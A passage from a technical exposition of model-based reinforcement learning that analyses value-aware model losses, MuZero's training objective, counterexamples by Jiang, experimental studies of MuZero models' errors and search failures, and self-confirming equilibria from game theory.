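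$$\mathcal{L}_{m,b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(v(\hat s_m) - \big(r_m + \gamma r_{m+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{b-1} r_{m+b-1} + \gamma^b\, \bar v(s_{m+b})\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

Here $\hat s_m$ is the state the model predicts after $m$ steps, $s_m$ is the real state at that time, and $r_m$ is the reward for the action taken there. The function $\bar v$ is a copy of the value function that stays fixed during the update.

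With $b = 0$ the target contains no rewards, and the loss becomes a sampled, multi-step form of the iterative loss. With $m = 0$ the loss no longer uses the model and becomes temporal-difference learning, the standard model-free method, which moves a state's value towards the rewards that followed plus the estimated value of a later state. MuZero's value loss for Atari combines $m$ from 0 to 5 with $b = 10$. TD-MPC, a related method for robot control, uses $b = 1$. The family doesn't include MuZero's separate losses for rewards and policies.

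### Why sampling favours a model that is too certain

A stochastic model gives a probability distribution over next states. The iterative loss uses the average value under that distribution, but this average is often impractical to calculate, so the program samples a next state and uses that state's value instead. This substitution changes which model has the lowest loss.

Let $X = v(\hat s')$ be the value of a next state drawn from the model, and $Y = v(s')$ the value of the real one. Given the starting state and action, the two draws are independent. Their difference has three parts:

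$$X - Y = \big(\mathbb{E}X - \mathbb{E}Y\big) + \big(X - \mathbb{E}X\big) - \big(Y - \mathbb{E}Y\big).$$

Squaring this and taking the average removes the cross terms, because the last two parts have mean zero and are independent of each other. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}X - \mathbb{E}Y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The loss is supposed to measure the squared difference in averages. $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ comes from the environment and is the same for every model, but $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ depends on the model, so training can lower the loss by making the model's predictions vary less, even if its average value becomes less accurate.

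Suppose the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, and a model predicts the state worth 1 with probability $q$. The squared difference between two draws is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so the expected loss is

$$0.2q + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8 - 0.6q.$$

| $q$ | Squared error in average value | Model's variance | Environment's variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
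| 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The true model has $q = 0.8$, but the loss is lowest at $q = 1$. An agent that plans with the selected model values the gamble at 1 and would reject a sure 0.9, although the gamble is worth only 0.8 on average. More data would not help, because the loss is already averaged over unlimited data. Training can also select a model that is too pessimistic. If the better outcome had a probability of 0.3, the loss would be $0.3 + 0.4q$, and training would select $q = 0$.

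Averaging $k$ samples from the model and comparing the average with the real outcome divides the model's variance by $k$. In the example, the best $q$ is 0.9 with four samples and about 0.83 with ten, so the error shrinks but doesn't disappear.

### Calibration and its correction

Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if, whenever the available models include one with no error on the measure of interest, only such models minimise the loss. Their analysis gives these results:

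| | Iterative loss ($m \ge 1$, $b = 0$) | MuZero's value loss ($m \ge 1$, $b \ge 1$) | Temporal-difference learning ($m = 0$, $b \ge 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic model | calibrated | calibrated | calibrated |
| stochastic model | uncalibrated, correctable | uncalibrated for value updates | calibrated |
| can train the model | yes | yes | no |
| can train the value function | no | yes, with a deterministic model | yes |

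The table in the paper lists deterministic and random environments separately, with the same result for both. In a deterministic environment, the true model has no variance, so a stochastic model that can become fully deterministic and accurate reaches zero loss. A model without enough capacity to do this stays partly random, and the variance term then distorts its training.

The correction subtracts an estimate of the model's variance. In the example, subtracting $q(1-q)$ from the expected loss gives

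$$0.8 - 0.6q - q(1-q) = (q - 0.8)^2 + 0.16,$$

which is lowest at the true $q = 0.8$. With $k \ge 2$ samples $\hat s_1, \ldots, \hat s_k$ from the model and their average value $\hat\mu$, an unbiased version is

$$\big(\hat\mu - v(s')\big)^2 - \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(v(\hat s_j) - \hat\mu\big)^2.$$

This matches the proof in the 2025 paper, which subtracts the model's variance divided by $k$. The formula in the paper's main text omits that division, so it subtracts too much when $k$ is greater than 2. With four samples, that formula would move the best $q$ in the example to 0.7.

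The correction is possible because a program can draw any number of samples from its model. In a better-known form of the problem, called double sampling, the unwanted variance comes from the environment. Removing it requires two independent outcomes from the same state, which an agent in the real world can rarely obtain.

### When the same loss trains the value function

MuZero's value loss also adjusts the value function, which causes another error when the model is stochastic. Suppose the model is perfect, and the two possible next states in the example are worth 1 and 0. The model may draw the good state when the real outcome was the bad one, and the loss then pulls the value of the good state towards 0. Because the model's draws are independent of the real outcomes, each state is compared with the same mixture of outcomes, and the loss is lowest when both states are valued at 0.8.

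The average is correct, but neither state has the right value. An agent that reached the bad state would reject a sure 0.5 there, because it believes the state is worth 0.8. Subtracting the model's variance doesn't solve this, because the corrected loss only requires the average over next states to be right. MuZero's terms with $m = 0$ do compare each real state with its own outcome, so they pull the values back towards 1 and 0. If the model's predictions share latent states with real observations, the combined loss produces a compromise.

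Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected iterative loss and, separately, the value function with temporal-difference learning.

### Why a deterministic model can be enough

MuZero itself avoids the variance term because its dynamics function makes a single prediction. Such a model can still give the correct average value one step ahead in a random environment. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves this using the fact that an average lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged. If the states form a connected continuum and the value function is continuous, some state has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that state.

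For example, under a policy of repairing worn pumps, a good pump has a value of about 77.1 and a worn one 64.4. After the agent runs a good pump, the expected value of the next state is 0.8 × 77.1 + 0.2 × 64.4, or about 74.6. A deterministic model can predict a latent state with that value, perhaps one that represents a slightly worn pump, although the real pump is always either good or worn.

The proof also assumes that transition probabilities change continuously with the state and that the encoder is continuous and gives different states different latent vectors. It shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it. If the only possible states were worth 1 and 0, no state would have the value 0.8, and the best deterministic prediction would again be 1. Even with a continuum of states, the predicted state only has to match the average value under one particular value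 function, so the model may give wrong results if it continues from that state for several steps.

Many recent systems add a loss that penalises the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next real observation. With squared error, this loss favours the average latent state, whose value can differ from the average value. If the next latent state is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $v(z) = z^2$, the average value is 1, but the average latent state is 0, whose value is 0. The latent-state loss and the value-aware loss agree in general only if the value function is a weighted sum of the latent state's components plus a constant.

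### What the experiments found

Earlier experiments, including those with the pendulum, suggested the iterative loss was too unstable to use. *λ-models* showed that much of this instability came from the choice of model. When Voelcker and colleagues used a model with a latent space and added the latent-prediction loss, the iterative loss performed about as well as MuZero's loss on simulated walking and running tasks. Without these additions, all eight runs of the iterative loss broke down before 100,000 steps.

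In the main comparison, value-aware losses had a decisive advantage over latent prediction alone on just one of three tasks, Humanoid-run, which was the hardest. With smaller networks, they also helped on the other two tasks, where MuZero's loss did better than the iterative one, probably because MuZero's targets contain real rewards.

To test the effect of randomness on value learning, the same researchers used small artificial environments with 50 states. They limited each model's capacity by restricting the rank of the matrix from which they computed its transition probabilities. The ranges below cover two sets of random environments and give the average error in the learned values:

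| Rank | Iterative loss | MuZero's loss | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 to 0.38 | 3.4 to 4.3 | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 2.8 to 3.3 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| 50 | below 0.003 | about 2.5 | below 0.003 |

At moderate capacity, the iterative loss clearly beat likelihood. At rank 50, where capacity is no longer restricted, the two performed equally well. At the lowest ranks, likelihood sometimes had the smaller error. MuZero's error remained large even when the model could represent the environment, but it almost disappeared when the researchers trained the value function separately. This supports their diagnosis that the error comes more from how MuZero's loss trains values than from how it trains the model.

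In a test on Humanoid-run, performance fell more sharply with MuZero's loss than with the iterative loss as the researchers added more noise to the robot's actions. At the highest noise level, MuZero's loss did no better than latent prediction alone. The proven value bias may not explain this drop, because the proof concerns a model that draws samples, while the networks in this test made deterministic predictions. According to the later paper's table, MuZero's loss is calibrated for deterministic models.

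In 2025 experiments, Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments, comparing models by the error in their value estimates for a fixed policy. The corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error, except in almost deterministic environments, where it had no advantage. Correcting MuZero's version of the loss helped less in environments with little randomness, because training tended to get stuck before the model's predictions became certain enough.

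They also trained agents on seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, using latent models that were either deterministic or stochastic (sampling from a normal distribution). With MuZero's loss, the correction clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks. The correction made less difference with the iterative loss, and little difference on the dog tasks with either loss. Although the simulator is deterministic, stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, possibly because their randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit small model errors. On the humanoid tasks, deterministic models with the uncorrected iterative loss did best overall.

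The correction therefore matters most in small problems with stochastic models, as theory predicts, but a deterministic model may work just as well in a large system. The humanoid agents failed completely without the latent-prediction part of the loss, and they also failed with that part alone.

### Jiang's three-state counterexample

Training on rewards can go wrong in a similar way. Jiang studies a simplified version of MuZero's loss that compares only predicted and real rewards over several steps. This loss is appealing because every model has to predict the same rewards, so an encoder can't make the task easier by discarding whatever is hard to predict.

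In Jiang's first example, an agent makes two choices. The first has no effect, and chance moves the agent to one of three states. The second choice, left or right, determines the reward:

| State | Reward for left | Reward for right | True probability | Wrong model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The actions in the data were chosen at random. To compute the loss, the program draws a state from the model, applies the recorded action to it and squares the difference between the predicted and real rewards. When the true model draws A or C, it matches the real state only half the time. The rewards therefore differ by 1 in half the cases, and the average loss is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 0.5, which is off by 0.5, so its loss is 1/4. The loss would favour the wrong model even with unlimited data. But an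 agent that goes left in A and right in C always earns 1, while the wrong model predicts 0.5.

The model's variance explains the difference between the two losses, as it did in the 0.8 example, but subtracting it here would only produce a tie, with a loss of 1/4 for each model. For any fixed choice of left or right, both models predict the correct average reward of 0.5. They differ only for a policy that reacts to the state. The loss never evaluates such a policy, because it applies the recorded action whatever state the model has drawn. Using a deterministic model wouldn't avoid the problem either, since the wrong model is deterministic.

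The example requires a random environment and a loss without value targets. If the loss also used the values of the reacting policy, which are 1 for A and C and 0.5 for B, it could distinguish the models. MuZero has value targets, so the example would fully apply to it only if those targets didn't reflect the benefit of reacting. B's absence from the data isn't the cause, since Jiang notes that the conclusion would hold even if B occurred occasionally.

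### Jiang's deterministic counterexample

In a deterministic environment, enough random data will eventually reveal every wrong reward prediction, but Jiang's other example shows that this may take far too long. The agent chooses left or right $H$ times. In the real environment, its choices don't affect which state comes next, and only the last choice affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. In the wrong model, the state records the whole sequence of choices. This model predicts the same rewards, except for a reward of 100 for choosing right every time.

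The policy of always going right is therefore worth 0, but the model predicts a value of 100. This error affects the reward loss only on a trajectory that goes right at every step. If choices are random, a trajectory does this with probability $2^{-H}$. For $H = 30$, that is about one in a billion, so a data set of a million trajectories would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. A planner using the model would give up a certain reward of 1 and receive nothing.

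The data are good by the usual standard, because each real state-action pair is at most twice as common under the always-right policy as in the data. Likelihood training would need very little of this data to reject the wrong model, which predicts a new state after the first move to the right, but the data show the same state as after a move to the left. The reward loss ignores that difference, so training with it requires data that cover whole sequences of actions.

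The counterexample also requires a fixed data set generated by random choices. If the agent could try its chosen policy, it would discover the error in the first trajectory. The model must also be able to represent states that the real environment never produces, or a latent state that records past actions. Jiang points out that the example fails if the data must cover the states that the policy would visit according to the model, because the data contain none of the invented states. This condition concerns a model that the agent can inspect, whereas the usual coverage condition concerns an unknown environment.

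## What these models get wrong away from the current policy

The wrong model in Jiang's deterministic example makes a single error, about a sequence of actions that the data almost never contain. Trained models make this kind of error and several others. Some arise because the data contain too little information to correct an error that the loss would penalise. Others would remain even with unlimited data, because no term in the loss depends on the quantity the model gets wrong.

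### Four kinds of error

Errors about actions never taken come from missing data. A few recorded repairs would expose the pump model's error about repair, because both MuZero's loss and likelihood training apply to every recorded action. Without recorded repairs, the model's prediction about repair depends on how the network happens to generalise from other states and actions.

Long rollouts also go wrong because they run past the steps that the training loss covers. In Atari, MuZero trains on segments of five imagined steps. Errors within those steps can come from limited data or capacity, but the loss has no term for later steps. The dynamics function may still work beyond five steps if its latent states resemble the ones it received in training, but the loss doesn't ensure that they do, even with more games of the same kind.

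A policy unlike the behaviour policy can combine familiar actions in unfamiliar sequences, as in Jiang's example, so there may be too little data to expose a wrong reward. Predicted values can also be wrong under a new policy, because their targets assume that the agent continues with the behaviour policy. Suppose an agent keeps running worn pumps, apart from a few experimental repairs. Its model can learn that repair leads to a good pump and that a good pump is worth about 61.4. Under a policy that repairs every worn pump, a good pump is worth 77.1, and more data from the behaviour policy would not correct the estimate.

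When the rewards change, the training loss is the main cause of error. *VPFlow* (2026), which describes a method for reaching goals using a fixed data set, treats two latent states as equivalent for a goal if the value function assigns them the same value. Suppose five rooms lie in a row and the goal is room 3. Rooms 2 and 4 are both one step away, so a model can confuse them without affecting any value. If the goal moves to room 5, room 4 is one step away and room 2 is three. The old data may be good enough to train a new model, but the loss did not require the old model to distinguish the two rooms. Training a model to predict observations would have required it to distinguish them if they looked different.

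| Error about | Are the data too few? | Does MuZero's loss leave it unconstrained? |
|---|---|---|
| actions never taken | yes | no |
| long rollouts | possibly, within the training length | yes, beyond the training length |
| policies unlike the behaviour policy | yes, for rewards along rare sequences | yes, for the values of those policies |
| tasks with changed rewards | not necessarily | yes |

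### Tests of trained MuZero models

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023, revised 2024), He, Moerland and colleagues looked for such errors in trained agents. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole for 100,000 steps, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander for a million, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000, saving each agent at several points during training. They chose deterministic environments that show the agent the full state because MuZero was designed for that setting.

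Their measure compares the rewards that the model predicts for a sequence of $h$ actions with the rewards that the environment gives for the same actions:

$$\left|\sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1}\big(r_{t+k} - \hat r_t^k\big)\right|.$$

The measure for a policy averages the difference over the sequences that the policy would choose, then takes the absolute value, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. It doesn't include the value function, so it tests only the latent states and rewards.

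The first test used the policy each agent was using to collect data. Predictions were almost perfect over short horizons. The error grew steadily with the horizon, even though the longest horizons (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout) were no longer than the training segments. Some growth is expected, because a longer sequence adds up more rewards, each with its own error.

He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that produced their data. Predicting the wrong rewards over the first few steps doesn't rule out proper value equivalence, as the motionless model shows. But MuZero's loss penalises every wrong reward, so the errors do show that the models fell short of their training objective.

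The next test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, which gives 256 sequences from each sampled state. The researchers ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the behaviour policy became more deterministic.

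Many of these sequences are ones that no sensible policy would choose, so the researchers also tested each saved model on policies that the same agent followed at other points in its training. Models were most accurate for the policy the agent was following when they were saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were highly inaccurate for later policies. The effect was less evident in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. A model that is inaccurate for better policies limits planning, because searching it more deeply won't reveal that those policies are better.

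### Search with and without the policy prior

To find out how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the agent's own policy prior or a uniform prior. In every case they removed the value network and instead estimated the value of each new state by continuing with random actions in the model and adding up the rewards. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

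With the uniform prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, while the same search worked with the true model. In Cart Pole, search in the learned model had some success after some training, but it needed more simulations than search in the true model and never performed as well.

The policy prior improved search in the learned model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search with the prior did better than the prior alone, given enough simulations, but the gain was much smaller than with the true model. In Breakout, more simulations improved the result, but it never exceeded what the agent achieved by following the prior without search.

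The prior directs simulations to promising actions, and results with the learned model suggested that it also keeps the search away from the model's errors. If it only directed simulations, a search without it should catch up as the number of simulations grows, but the gap didn't close quickly. The prior imitates the policy that collects the data, so actions with a high prior are common in the data, and the model tends to be accurate about them.

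The researchers checked this directly in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the prior favoured, and the model made smaller errors along the simulated paths. They did not report this check for the other environments or for later in training. But when the prior rules out an action, the model gets no new data about it, so errors about that action can persist.

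Jinke He and colleagues end by speculating about why MuZero succeeds. Since the model supports only limited improvement through planning, its main contribution may be to give the network a more powerful way of representing values and policies. It would then work much like earlier networks that imitate planning in their layers but train only on the final result. Their experiments did not test this idea. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hamrick and colleagues' agents did much worse when trained without tree search.

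### Latent rollouts that leave the encoded states

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained agents on MountainCar and examined their latent states. In this task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car's state is its position and velocity. The agents they visualised had latent states of only four numbers, which they projected into three dimensions.

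The encoder largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, although neither appears in the loss. It also stretched the grid, placing some neighbouring MountainCar states far apart. These states have very different values because the car can't move directly from one to the other.

The researchers then encoded every real observation along one successful run. Separately, they encoded only the first observation and let the dynamics function predict the rest from the recorded actions. The two paths through the latent space did not overlap. The predicted states seemed to occupy a different region, and the researchers saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

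Such drift does not always cause an error in value. Suppose a latent state has two components and the value function is $v(z) = 100 z_1$. The encoder represents a situation as (0.6, 0.1), while the dynamics function predicts (0.6, 0.9). Both have a value of 60. If the second component also has no effect on the policy or on later predictions, the difference is harmless. A prediction of (0.5, 0.1) would be much closer to the encoded state, but its value would be off by 10.

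De Vries and colleagues tested whether the drifting states were still useful by giving agents real observations only at intervals and making them rely on their predicted latent states in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, although they had trained on rollouts of only three steps. With longer gaps, performance declined for every version except one, which had an added loss that pulled predicted states towards encoded ones. That version kept solving the task with up to 200 steps between observations. These results come from a single repetition on a simple task. They show that the model remained useful along the agent's own path, but not that it was right about other actions.

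Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied larger games: 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their agents differed from standard MuZero. They added a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures and, for the Atari games, a loss that pulls predicted and encoded states together. In the board games, pictures decoded from long rollouts became blurred but still followed the course of the game. In the Atari games, the pictures stayed close to the real game for about five steps, the length of the training segments, and then deteriorated.

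Predictions were also generally worse for positions from the beginning of training than for recent ones. The agents had once played such positions themselves, so a model can be inaccurate about situations that were once common in its data.

Predicted values degraded less than predicted pictures. In Go, the value predicted for a single state became less accurate as the rollout got longer, but the average over 15 or 30 successive predictions had a much smaller error because predictions that were too high offset others that were too low. Tree search uses such averages. In Gomoku, the error stopped growing after a while. In Pong, it also stayed within limits, but averaging didn't reduce it because the errors tended to have the same sign. When the Gomoku model continued past the end of a game, its values still matched the result for about 10 steps.

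Guei and colleagues argue that planning corrects the model's inaccuracies, because a tree search still converges on the best action if the errors in its value estimates average out to zero. But they measured the averaging in games that the agents had played. Errors about moves the agents never make need not average out, and no number of simulations would remove a consistent overestimate of one move. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agents already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

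### When search fails with an accurate model

A failed search does not prove that the model is wrong. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares two algorithms for controlling simulated bodies. TD-MPC2 chooses each action by sampling action sequences, running them through a latent model for three steps and adding an estimate of the final state's value. MR.Q learns a similar model but uses it only to train its internal representation, and chooses actions with a learned policy.

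Adding TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q lowered performance on 16 of 17 tasks, while the same search helped TD-MPC2 on 12 of them. The models' accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was similar overall. On a humanoid standing task, MR.Q's predictions of a trajectory's value were off by about 4 and TD-MPC2's by about 41, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

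Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimated values. Both algorithms train the value function to evaluate the learned policy. Once search chooses the actions, the data no longer show what happens when the agent follows that policy, so the value function must estimate the value of actions the agent may not have taken. Some of these estimates are too high, and search will find them because it looks for high values.

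Choosing the highest estimate is enough to create a bias, even when the errors average zero. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is then 1 unless all ten are too low, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. The agent can learn the true value by taking the chosen action. If it doesn't, and training keeps using the estimate, the error can spread to the estimates for earlier states.

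Adding search to MR.Q led to overestimated values in nearly every environment. The one task on which search helped, a four-legged robot called Ant, had the smallest overestimate. To test the explanation further, the researchers trained ten value functions and always used the lowest of their estimates, along with a few smaller changes. The average scores below are for the five Gym tasks, on a scale where an older model-free method scores 1:

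| Algorithm | Score |
|---|---|
| MR.Q without search | 1.46 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 |
| MR.Q with search, ten value functions and smaller changes | 1.54 |

The score of the last version fell by 0.63 when it used two value functions instead of ten. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation across tasks, because nothing else in the algorithm changed, including the search. But lower value estimates did not make search worthwhile everywhere. On another group of tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite, the improved version still scored slightly below MR.Q without search.

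The paper also claims that search can fail even with a perfect model and a perfect value function, but the evidence for this is a toy example. In a chain of states, one action moves the agent forward and every other action traps it forever. A search that tries $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, with $A$ actions to choose from at each step, finds the one useful sequence with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

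With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences sampled uniformly at random, the probability that the sample includes a particular sequence is about 0.63 for three steps and one in ten million for ten. The agent could avoid the failure by choosing the highest-value action at each step. Practical methods such as TD-MPC2 also use a policy to suggest sequences, which reduces the problem.

Despite these findings, the searches in *What model does MuZero learn?* probably failed because of the learned model. The search did not use the value network, so inflated value estimates can't have misled it. The same search worked with the true model, so the number of simulations and the lack of a prior can't explain the failures on their own. The comparison shows that errors in the learned model were enough to make this kind of search fail.

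The experiment doesn't show which of the model's errors were responsible, because it combined errors about unlikely actions with errors in long rollouts. Random rollouts take actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes, and they continued beyond the length of the training segments. In Lunar Lander, they could last 128 steps in a model trained on 10-step segments, and in Breakout 32 steps in a model trained on five-step segments. In Cart Pole, where search partly worked, the figures were 16 and 10. Three environments are too few to separate the two kinds of error.

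The comparison also doesn't show how much these errors hurt a normal MuZero agent, which searches a few steps ahead and then relies on its value network. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the true simulator, normal search barely improved, and search without the prior still performed poorly. De Vries and colleagues found a larger difference in Cart Pole, where agents with a perfect model solved the task consistently and MuZero agents solved it about 75 percent of the time. But the agents with the perfect model had it throughout training, so they also had better data and targets. For a trained agent in ordinary use, the value network's errors about unfamiliar actions may matter more than those of the dynamics function.

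### Would a model trained for prediction do better?

He and colleagues did not test a likelihood-trained model for comparison, so their results don't show whether the errors are specific to value-based training. They suggest that models trained with other losses might generalise better from small amounts of data, because predicting observations gives a model more to learn from than predicting rewards and values.

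*Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) points out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which likelihood training reduces, gives an upper bound on value-aware losses. The bound holds for any value function whose values stay within a fixed range, which helps when rewards change or when a new policy recombines recorded transitions. But it applies only to the states and actions in the data.

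Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, criticise both likelihood and value-aware losses for weighting errors by how often each state and action occurs in the data. Their alternative trains the model against the worst combination of a value function $v$ and a weighting $w$, each from a chosen set:

$$\min_{\hat p}\ \max_{w,\,v}\ \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[w(s,a)\left(\sum_{\hat s'} \hat p(\hat s' \mid s,a)\, v(\hat s') - v(s')\right)\right]\right|.$$

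As in distribution correction, the right weight for a state-action pair is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency in the data. For the policy that spends about 15 percent of its discounted time on repairs, each repair needs a weight of about 15 if repairs make up 1 percent of the data. If the data contains no repairs, weighting cannot correct for their absence, so the guarantee requires the data to contain every action the policy would take.

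The nearest comparisons within MuZero are agents also trained to reconstruct observations. Hamrick and colleagues found that reconstruction made little difference. The agents Guei and colleagues studied also had a decoder, but their predictions were still worse for unfamiliar positions. These agents were also trained on rewards and values, so they can't show what a model trained only for prediction would do.

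Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested a purely predictive model. They trained a network to generate video of a robot arm from its actions, and used GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, to judge whether the robot in the generated video had completed its task. Some of the training data came from a robot policy called OpenVLA. The researchers evaluated this policy and then versions of it with random noise added to the actions, and compared the results with those from a conventional simulator. For the original policy, the figures below are averages over four groups of tasks:

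| Policy | Success rate in the simulator | Success rate in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The video model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate in all four groups of tasks and overestimated the success rate of every unfamiliar policy. When GPT-4o judged videos with known outcomes, it rarely labelled a failure as a success, so the video model was probably generating successes that would not have happened. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the video model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it gave the least noisy of them a higher success rate than the original policy, which actually succeeded about seven times as often. The estimate of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so another set of runs might reverse that order.

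The experiment shows that a model that predicts whole observations can still seriously overestimate a policy that differs from the one that produced its data. It did not include a value-based model trained on the same videos, so it can't show which kind of model makes larger errors.

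## How a policy and its model can confirm each other

An agent's model affects the data the agent collects as well as its plans. The pump model that is wrong about repair leads the agent to run every worn pump, so the agent never records a repair that could correct the model. Game theorists began to study this kind of trap in the late 1980s.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given what the others do, and players have correct beliefs even about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define a weaker condition in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy must be best given that player's beliefs, but the beliefs need to be correct only in the situations that actually arise (the path of play). Beliefs about other situations can be wrong, and players never observe anything that contradicts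 them, however often they repeat the game.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example based on a model by Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution of income, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Under high redistribution, the citizen doesn't invest and the government's payoff is 1.5. Under low redistribution, the citizen would invest and the payoff would be 2. But the government believes the citizen wouldn't invest under low redistribution either, which would make the payoff only 1. It therefore keeps redistribution high and never learns that its belief is wrong.

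Fudenberg and Levine contrast this case with one in which a ruler takes the peasants' whole crop in wartime and a quarter of it in peacetime. An adviser sees that the high tax brings in 4 and the low tax 1, and recommends the high tax at all times. The peasants then stop planting, revenue falls to zero, and the mistake becomes obvious. An error that makes a bad policy look good is easier to discover than one that makes a good policy look bad, because only the first leads to the policy being tried.

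Experiments suggest that people can lose money by acting on untested beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish between losses that players could recognise from what they had observed and losses that they could discover only by trying something else. Proposers' losses of the second kind were three to five times as large as the losses that responders knowingly accepted by refusing offers.

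### One agent and its learned model

Fudenberg and Levine treat chance as an additional player, called nature, whose behaviour the others may have to learn. An agent in a Markov decision process faces only nature, which chooses the next state. Applied to this case, their definition makes a policy $\pi$ and a model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ self-confirming if:

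1. $\pi$ is optimal in the model.
2. $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a)$ and $\tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a) = p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for every state-action pair that $\pi$ reaches.

The always-run policy and the pump model meet both conditions. The second condition ensures that the model gives the current policy its true value in every state the policy visits. If another policy $\pi'$ is truly better in such a state, then

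$$\tilde v_{\pi'}(s) \le \tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) < v_{\pi'}(s).$$

The model must therefore underestimate every better policy. Jiang's deterministic counterexample instead involves an overestimate, which an agent would discover by acting on it.

This conclusion holds only if the agent compares all policies in its model. MuZero's search doesn't, so it can leave an overestimate untested too.

### Three right turns

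Suppose an agent enters a maze with three junctions. Turning left at any of them ends the attempt with a reward of 1. Turning right at the first two leads to the next junction, and turning right at the third ends the attempt with a reward of 3. The model is correct about everything except this last reward, which it predicts will be 0.5. Attempts are short, so rewards are not discounted.

The model predicts that going left earns 1 and that the full right-hand route earns 0.5. The agent goes left and receives 1, as predicted. The model's training error is therefore zero, whether the loss measures next states, rewards or values, so training doesn't change the model. The agent earns 2 less than the best policy on every attempt.

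If the agent turns right by chance 1 percent of the time at each junction, then in a million attempts it will turn right at the first junction about 10,000 times, reach the third junction about 100 times and complete the route about once. It needs roughly 693,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing the reward of 3. A table of rewards could store that observation immediately. But if a neural network trains on all million attempts with equal weight, its squared error of $2.5^2 = 6.25$ on that observation adds only 0.00000625 to the average loss.

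Attempts that stop halfway all yield 1, so they don't reveal the reward. Partial evidence can even mislead. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency wants two countries to grant monopolies to a foreign investor. When one country refuses, the investor puts everything into the other. The agency therefore observes a welfare of 0 without a monopoly and an average of 3.3 with one. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest, and welfare would be 4 in each. If each country refused independently 10 percent of the time, both would refuse only 1 percent of the time.

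Fudenberg and Levine report that very patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about play one step off the path, but that false beliefs about play two or more steps away can persist. One reason is that players who move only off the path rarely get a turn, so they gain little by experimenting. The maze is different because one agent controls all three turns and could decide to take them together. To do that deliberately, it would need some reason to think the route might yield more than 1, and a model whose only prediction is 0.5 provides none.

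### When the agent can't represent the true environment

In the maze, the agent could represent the correct reward but lacked the data to learn it. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) distinguishes this from misspecification, where the truth lies outside the set of models the agent considers. A misspecified agent, such as a neural network with too little capacity to represent the truth, can be wrong even about what it observes every day.

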